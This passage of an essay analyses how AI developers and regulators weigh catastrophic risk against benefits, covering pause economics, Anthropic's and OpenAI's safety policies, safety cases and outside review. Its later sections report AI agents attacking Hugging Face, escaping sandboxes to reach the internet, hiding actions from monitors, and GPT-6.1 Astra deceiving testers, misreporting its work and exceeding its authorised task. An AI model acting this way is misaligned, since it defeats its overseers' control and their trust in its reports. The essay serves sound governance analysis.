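The top row is "none" because a 20% risk is too high to accept for growth alone, so any delay is an improvement. If safety research cut the risk by 10% a year, the risk would fall from 20% to 16.2% in two years, a reduction of 3.8 points. The delay would then be worthwhile in every row except the last, where the reduction would be slightly too small.

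A lower starting risk weakens the argument for delay. If the risk were 5% today, the same research would lower it by only about 1 point in two years, and the delay would be worthwhile only if AI brought growth without longer lives. Amodei's proposal therefore makes most sense to someone who thinks the danger is substantial and that researchers would use the time well. Simply waiting to see what happens would achieve less. In the example based on Acemoglu and Lensman, two years without a disaster reduce the chance that the technology is disastrous only from 20% to 17%.

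The calculation also assumes that everyone waits. Bostrom lists ways in which a pause could backfire:

- Development might continue in secret, in less careful countries, or in military projects exempt from the pause.
- Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends.
- The authorities might need oppressive powers to enforce it.
- A temporary pause might become permanent.

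Bostrom is less worried about a leading company using up its lead to take extra precautions. This approach needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, but he thinks the current lead is only a few months. He suggests that if American and Chinese developers were level, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check compliance. Amodei wants something similar, although Bostrom expects a pause to help most shortly before the release of the most dangerous systems.

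### Whose lives count?

Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. Bostrom leaves them out of his 2026 paper, but notes that if they count, even very long delays could be best, as he showed in 2003. Suppose another 100 billion people will live if humanity survives, and that each counts as much as someone alive today. A two-year delay that led to 124 million deaths would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by just over 0.1 percentage points.

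Jones found that concern for future people can favour either caution or risk-taking. When he discounted the future less, the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption (with γ = 2) fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halved the death rate, discounting less raised the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would live longer too. This is an argument against giving up AI for ever, but a weak one against a short delay, since those later generations would lose very little from it.

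Jones's models also treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Each person faces the same chance of dying in both cases, but survivors can rebuild and have children only in the second. Jones acknowledges that many people see a difference between the two, and that accounting for it could lower the acceptable risk.

The models also largely leave out who gets the benefits. Jones assumes consumption grows equally fast for everyone. In the vaccine example, country B shares the danger of an outbreak but receives no vaccines. For people in country B, g and therefore g/δ are zero, so no risk is worth taking, however much country A gains.

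Even if everyone's consumption grew at the same rate, people would disagree about the risk. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 years to someone who consumes twice the average. At a 2% yearly risk, the poorer person should want to run the AI and the average person should not. At 1%, the average person should want to run it and the richer person should not. Bostrom similarly concludes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more reason to want superintelligence soon, but this is true only if they can expect to get the treatment or the money.

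### Whose decision is it?

Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, and he is the one who dies if it goes wrong. A company that launches a dangerous AI puts everyone at risk, including people who have refused that risk, and it profits if the launch goes well.

The people who build AI may be unusually willing to gamble. SIEPR quotes Jones as saying that entrepreneurs who are very tolerant of risk "may not have the average person's risk tolerance". Binder's earlier analysis of timing, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, suggests that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks.

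A higher life expectancy also doesn't show that people would agree to the gamble. Bostrom admits that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. He accounts for this by assuming mild risk aversion, under which someone would want about a 60% chance of success before accepting. Many people would presumably want much better odds, particularly if they had young children.

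Defenders of a quick launch can reply that nobody asked the dying to consent to a delay. That is a fair point, and it is why the number of deaths during a delay matters. But most people think it is worse to impose a new danger on someone than to fail to rescue them from an existing one. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably save the patient's life.

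### When nobody knows the probability

All these calculations need a probability of extinction, which nobody can measure. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. These are informed opinions rather than measured frequencies like an airline's accident rate, and the researchers could all be wrong in the same direction.

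Someone who is unsure of the risk can average over the possibilities. Suppose a person with logarithmic utility thinks the yearly extinction risk in Jones's model is equally likely to be 1% or 2%. Her best plan is to run the AI for about seven and a half years and accept an 11% chance of extinction. This means she stops more than 30 years too early if the true figure is 1%, and should never have started if it is 2%. The calculation is correct given her beliefs, but she has few reasons for those beliefs, so it is a weak guide to what she should do.

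The size of the benefit is just as uncertain. Jones's 10% growth and Bostrom's 1,400 years are assumptions about a technology that does not yet exist. A company that wanted to justify a launch could choose a large benefit and a small risk, and its opponents could do the reverse. The models are still useful because both sides must state their numbers to use them, and anyone can then change a number and see whether the conclusion still holds.

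### A fixed limit instead

Someone who distrusts these calculations can use the threshold sense of "safe" and reject any system whose risk of catastrophe exceeds a fixed limit. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* describes a related idea, the precautionary principle, which calls for slowing down and learning more when an activity could cause irreparable harm.

Setting a limit on risk has advantages over weighing risk against benefits. Nobody has to estimate how much richer or healthier AI will make people, so exaggerated promises can't justify a larger risk. A limit also protects people who share the danger but not the benefits. However, someone still has to show that the risk is below the limit, which is very difficult when the limit is low and the system is new.

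The main weakness of a fixed limit is that delay also costs lives. The economist who wrote the Oman Observer article makes this point about a pause, which would hold back advances such as better cancer detection. If superintelligence really could prevent most deaths, the cost would be enormous. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and the limit is one in a million, like the regulator's limit in the vaccine example:

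| Limit | Delay if the risk falls by 10% a year | Delay if it halves each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 years | 4 years |
| 0.1% | 50 years | 8 years |
| One in a million | 116 years | 18 years |

With the strictest limit and slow progress, almost everyone alive today would die before the launch. At 62 million deaths a year, about 1.1 billion people would die during even the 18-year delay. A supporter of the limit has to believe that near certainty of humanity's survival justifies these deaths, or doubt that superintelligence would have prevented them.

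A limit on AI would delay far fewer benefits if it covered only systems that could cause a catastrophe. Hospitals could continue to use AI for breast screening, and researchers could continue to look for drugs with models that would not help an attacker. The limit would then delay only the benefits that safer systems could not provide. Those may be a small share of AI's benefits for ordinary medicine, but they are most of the expected benefits for anyone who thinks superintelligence will cure ageing.

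## Who decides that the benefits justify the risks, and by what test?

A limit on catastrophic risk is only useful if someone checks whether a system exceeds it. A regulator examines the evidence for the riskiest new medical devices before the maker can sell them, but the developers of the most capable AI models usually choose the tests, run them and decide whether their own models have passed.

### What the law requires

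Under American rules, a medical device counts as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks, whereas ISO/IEC's guide defines safety as keeping risk to a tolerable level. The device's maker must support its case with valid scientific evidence, and the Food and Drug Administration decides whether that evidence is good enough.

Laws on advanced AI are closer to the threshold sense. The European Union's AI Act will require makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to reduce the remaining risk until it is acceptable. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and can show that they do by following a code of practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies. It records why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might make that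 reasoning fail. If, for example, a serious incident undermines the reasoning, the company updates its report on the model.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

None of these laws gives a figure for how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI's framework, which it wrote to meet the Californian and European rules, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This sets how severe a harm must be for the framework to apply, but not how likely that harm can be before the risk is unacceptable. The imaginary vaccine system would clearly be covered, but its maker would still have to decide whether a 1% yearly chance of an outbreak was acceptable.

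Lawmakers rely heavily on companies' own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, notes that new laws increasingly use these documents to hold companies to account. Companies that can be punished for breaking their commitments have a reason to keep those commitments vague.

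### How Anthropic weighs benefits and risks

Anthropic openly weighs benefits against risks. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on July 8, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each kind of catastrophic threat, it estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards. It then has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and if so why. The decision goes through four steps:

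1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, look for weaknesses in it.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.
4. They tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with no financial stake in the company that helps to choose its directors.

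The board and the trust normally learn of the decision after the two executives have made it. They have to approve the report only if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major part in the decision. Anthropic uses this term for the argument that its own systems look less risky given the risks that other companies' systems pose anyway.

Before February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to bringing the absolute risk from its models down to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The company now recommends such a standard for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to meeting it alone. It has therefore moved some way from the threshold sense of "safe" towards the balancing sense, at least for its own decisions.

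The policy is much more detailed about risks than about benefits. Anthropic requires a fuller analysis of the benefits only when it both judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. Otherwise, an explanation is enough. The policy gives no unit for measuring benefits and no method for comparing them with a small chance of catastrophe, and the company doesn't have to show who receives them. A reader who disagrees with Anthropic's judgement therefore has much less reasoning to examine than a critic of Jones's economic model does.

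The fuller analysis may also count the company's ability to contribute to safety research and public policy as a benefit. The benefit is real if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. But almost any release helps a company stay at the front of the industry, so the same argument could justify almost all of them.

### Would someone else do it anyway?

Anthropic defends its policy change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's sensible choice leads to a bad result for everyone. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

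A pause can increase harm. Suppose a careful company's model causes one serious accident per million tasks and its rival's causes three. Over 10 million tasks, the careful company's model causes 10 accidents. If the company withdraws the model and every customer switches to the rival, there will be 30. But if fewer than a third of the tasks move to the rival, there will be fewer than 10. Whether a pause increases harm therefore depends on how many tasks would move, which the company should try to estimate instead of assuming that all of them would.

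Marginal risk is a more troublesome idea when applied to deliberate misuse. If five companies sell equally capable models and a would-be poisoner needs only one, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would make no difference. Each model's marginal risk is therefore zero, even though withdrawing all five would remove the danger. This is a good argument for a rule that binds all five companies.

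The argument is even weaker for loss of control. A developer's agent is no less likely to escape because a rival's agent might also escape, so each new agent adds to the total risk.

The result also depends on what a developer compares its model with. Suppose novices have a 1% chance of making a dangerous virus with existing tools, and each new model raises that chance by a fifth over the previous best. No single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the chance is about 6.2%. Comparing every model with the same baseline avoids this problem. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with what the tools available in 2021 could provide. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of these weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline.

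Anthropic has put some limits on its own use of the marginal risk argument. It promises to admit when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risks others already pose. When it uses the argument, it also has to describe how it warned the public and encouraged regulation.

It makes two firmer commitments about "highly capable" models, which it defines as those able to replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or to speed up AI progress dramatically. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

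Neither commitment applies in a close race against one careless rival, which may be the most dangerous case. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case too, but that is only an intention, and it leaves the decision to the company.

### OpenAI's limit

OpenAI's framework has no step in which the company weighs benefits. OpenAI will not deploy a model unless safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. For cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control, it sorts models into three tiers by what they can do. In the top tier for weapons, for example, a model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish with the right equipment and no human help.

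Some of the rules deliberately err towards caution. OpenAI treats a model's score on a one-off test of its abilities as a minimum, because users may find ways to make the model perform better. The company has also treated models as dangerous when it could not rule out that they had crossed a threshold.

But a tier describes a capability, and OpenAI still has to decide how much risk is acceptable once a model reaches it. The framework calls the decision that a model has crossed a threshold a "holistic judgment" and sets no maximum probability for a catastrophe. The people who make these judgments know how much a release is worth to the company and its customers, so benefits could easily influence their decisions without anyone writing that down. Anthropic's approach at least requires the company to state its reasons.

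| Rules | Test | Who decides before release |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Probable health benefits outweigh probable risks | The regulator, for the riskiest new devices |
| EU rules for the most capable models | Systemic risks are acceptable | The developer |
| California's frontier law | The developer follows its own published framework | The developer |
| Anthropic's policy | Benefits justify the risks | Two executives, plus the board and trust if marginal risk is important |
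| OpenAI's framework | Remaining risk is acceptable | The company, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |

### What OpenAI did in 2026

A company's behavior when applying its test requires a sacrifice is better evidence than the test's wording. OpenAI repeatedly stopped work on its most capable models in the second half of 2026.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then let them resume one workload at a time. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), it also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

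OpenAI reported that the precautions brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring the models used about 20% as much computing power as running them. If the monitors raise an alarm about a serious breach, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, after setting new safety and security requirements. About three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped again. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws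 and resumed training on October 1.

So OpenAI was too confident when it decided in August that its research was secure enough to continue. A developer can follow its own procedure honestly and still get the wrong answer, because the procedure depends on what its staff know about their systems. The second pause did at least benefit outsiders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the exercise uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Brotli's developers have since released updated versions.

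OpenAI also gave up the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, shelving the model at the end of September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. These faults are most dangerous when nobody is watching closely, and OpenAI had designed the model to handle more complex work with less human help.

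Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off in anything to do with safety and alignment, but that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". So OpenAI recognised the lost benefits but applied a threshold anyway. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back.

OpenAI's decision not to release the model is the best evidence so far that a developer will withhold a valuable model because of its own safety test. It doesn't show how the company would behave under more pressure, because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell and so lost an improvement rather than its whole business. Outsiders also don't know exactly where the safety threshold was or how far below it the model fell. If OpenAI releases a corrected version, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the model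 improved or the threshold changed.

### When the seller counts the benefits

A developer earns money from a successful release but would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. It also chooses most of the tests and knows more about the model than anyone who might object. This can bias its decision even if all its staff are honest, because someone who hopes to release a model may look harder for mistakes in a bad test result than in a good one.

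Judgement matters more as the tests become less decisive. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so needed assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". An organisation that can revise its own test every few weeks is also less constrained than one that has to persuade a regulator. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, though most of the changes were small and some strengthened oversight, for instance by letting the trust request an outside review.

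Even unbiased companies would release too many dangerous systems if each decided alone. Suppose a system would do more harm than good, and each of six companies has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. The most optimistic company in effect decides for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. A shared decision would reduce this problem more than better judgement within each company would.

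The developers have some good replies. They understand their models better than anyone else, and a regulator without that knowledge might block useful systems and miss dangerous ones. They have also asked for outside rules. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers, deciding which of them must make an argument for safety and whether it is good enough. OpenAI takes a similar view of AI that improves itself without human involvement. It wrote, in a statement quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, that the decision whether to proceed with such AI must depend partly on "informed democratic choices" about the benefits and risks.

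It is harder to say how people would make such a choice. If voters in country A approve the vaccine system, people in country B share the danger but have no vote. International standards, which OpenAI also supports, could give country B a say, but only if its government helps write them.

### Safety cases

An alternative to trusting a company's overall judgement is to make it set out its argument for others to challenge. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes a safety case as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk. Aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people already use safety cases. The main claim might be that an agent has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster during training. The developer divides this into smaller claims, for instance about the sandbox and monitoring, and gives evidence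 for each.

OpenAI relies on three main safeguards: training the model to behave well, restricting what it can reach, and monitoring what it does. If each fails one time in 100 and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But if there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a single fault disables all three, the chance of all three failing rises to about one in 1,000.

Such a fault is quite possible, because a model skilled enough to break out of a sandbox may also be skilled enough to interfere with its monitor. A reviewer should therefore spend less time checking the three separate figures and more time checking whether the safeguards are independent.

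OpenAI's proposed guidelines would have several senior managers review the safety case for each large run of reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the managers responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, and each reviewer should be able to veto the run. One pessimist would then be enough to stop it, the reverse of the situation between companies, where one optimist is enough to go ahead. If three reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of missing a serious fault, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. In practice, they would work for the same company and read much the same evidence, so a misleading test result that fooled one would probably fool the others.

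The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines also cover only training by reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside or outside the company. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it may be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. Engineers who certify aircraft can rely on decades of knowledge about how metal fails, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how a more capable model will deceive its testers.

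Anthropic takes a similar approach. Its policy used to list the controls that future models would need, but the company found this too rigid and now recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. It acknowledges that people may disagree about what counts as a good argument. Developers can adapt an argument to new dangers, which might soon make a list of controls out of date, but an argument is harder to check than a list and needs a competent and sceptical reader.

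### Letting outsiders check

One argument for outside readers is what they have already found. In a pilot review in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that works on AI safety, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. A safety case that relied on the monitor would have been wrong, however carefully the company's managers had read it. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

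Anthropic has rules to keep its outside reviewers independent. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in the company, and its success should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to hire it. The individual reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the Risk Report and can publish whatever they like about it, including criticism, except for confidential details.

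These rules are good, but Anthropic must get a full review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and also leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not properly judge the risk. The trust can ask for a review at other times. Reviewers receive the report after the executives have approved it, and within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, which can embarrass the company but can't stop a release.

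The reviewers' task also concerns mainly the risks. They consider whether the report gives enough information, whether its reasoning is strong and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. Nobody has to estimate the benefits independently, although the company's decision depends on them as well as on the risks. An economist or a doctor with no stake in the company could check whether a model is likely to speed up medical research as much as its maker claims, and whether a less dangerous model would do nearly as well.

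Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review, so it is treating the practice as an experiment. That is a fair reason to start cautiously, but also to commission more reviews while the risks are still fairly low, since reviewers need practice too.

### A limit for every developer

A company that stops alone can't tell whether its rivals are being equally careful, a complaint OpenAI made about its September pause. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold.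 The limits could rise as the safeguards improved. A common standard like this would let a company be careful without falling behind, which is also what Anthropic wants from its recommendations to the industry.

The proposal limits capability instead of limiting risk directly, because nobody can measure the probability of losing control of a system that does not yet exist. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the safety requirements to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

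To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the pieces of text that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A model that gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, so it is about as uncertain as someone choosing at random among four words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum.

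Perplexity is appealing because it changes fairly smoothly as models improve and doesn't depend on exam questions that soon become too easy. But it is hard to compare between companies. If another company's model gave the same passage the same overall probability but divided it into eight pieces instead of four, its perplexity would be 2 instead of 4, even though it predicted the text no better.

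Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, first proposed the limits in an essay on November 22. He acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories. He also admits that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer could therefore stay within the limit while making its model much better at planning or hacking, so the other tests would be very important.

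Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should apply. Six technology companies committed to develop safety standards when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, and Altman hopes the discussion will help them do so. The accord relies on the companies to regulate themselves, and no court can enforce it.

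OpenAI has also left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. It has published its models' perplexity over time to encourage a common measure, but InfoCom reports that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A rival deciding whether to hold back a model would have to trust OpenAI's report of how close it was to the limit.
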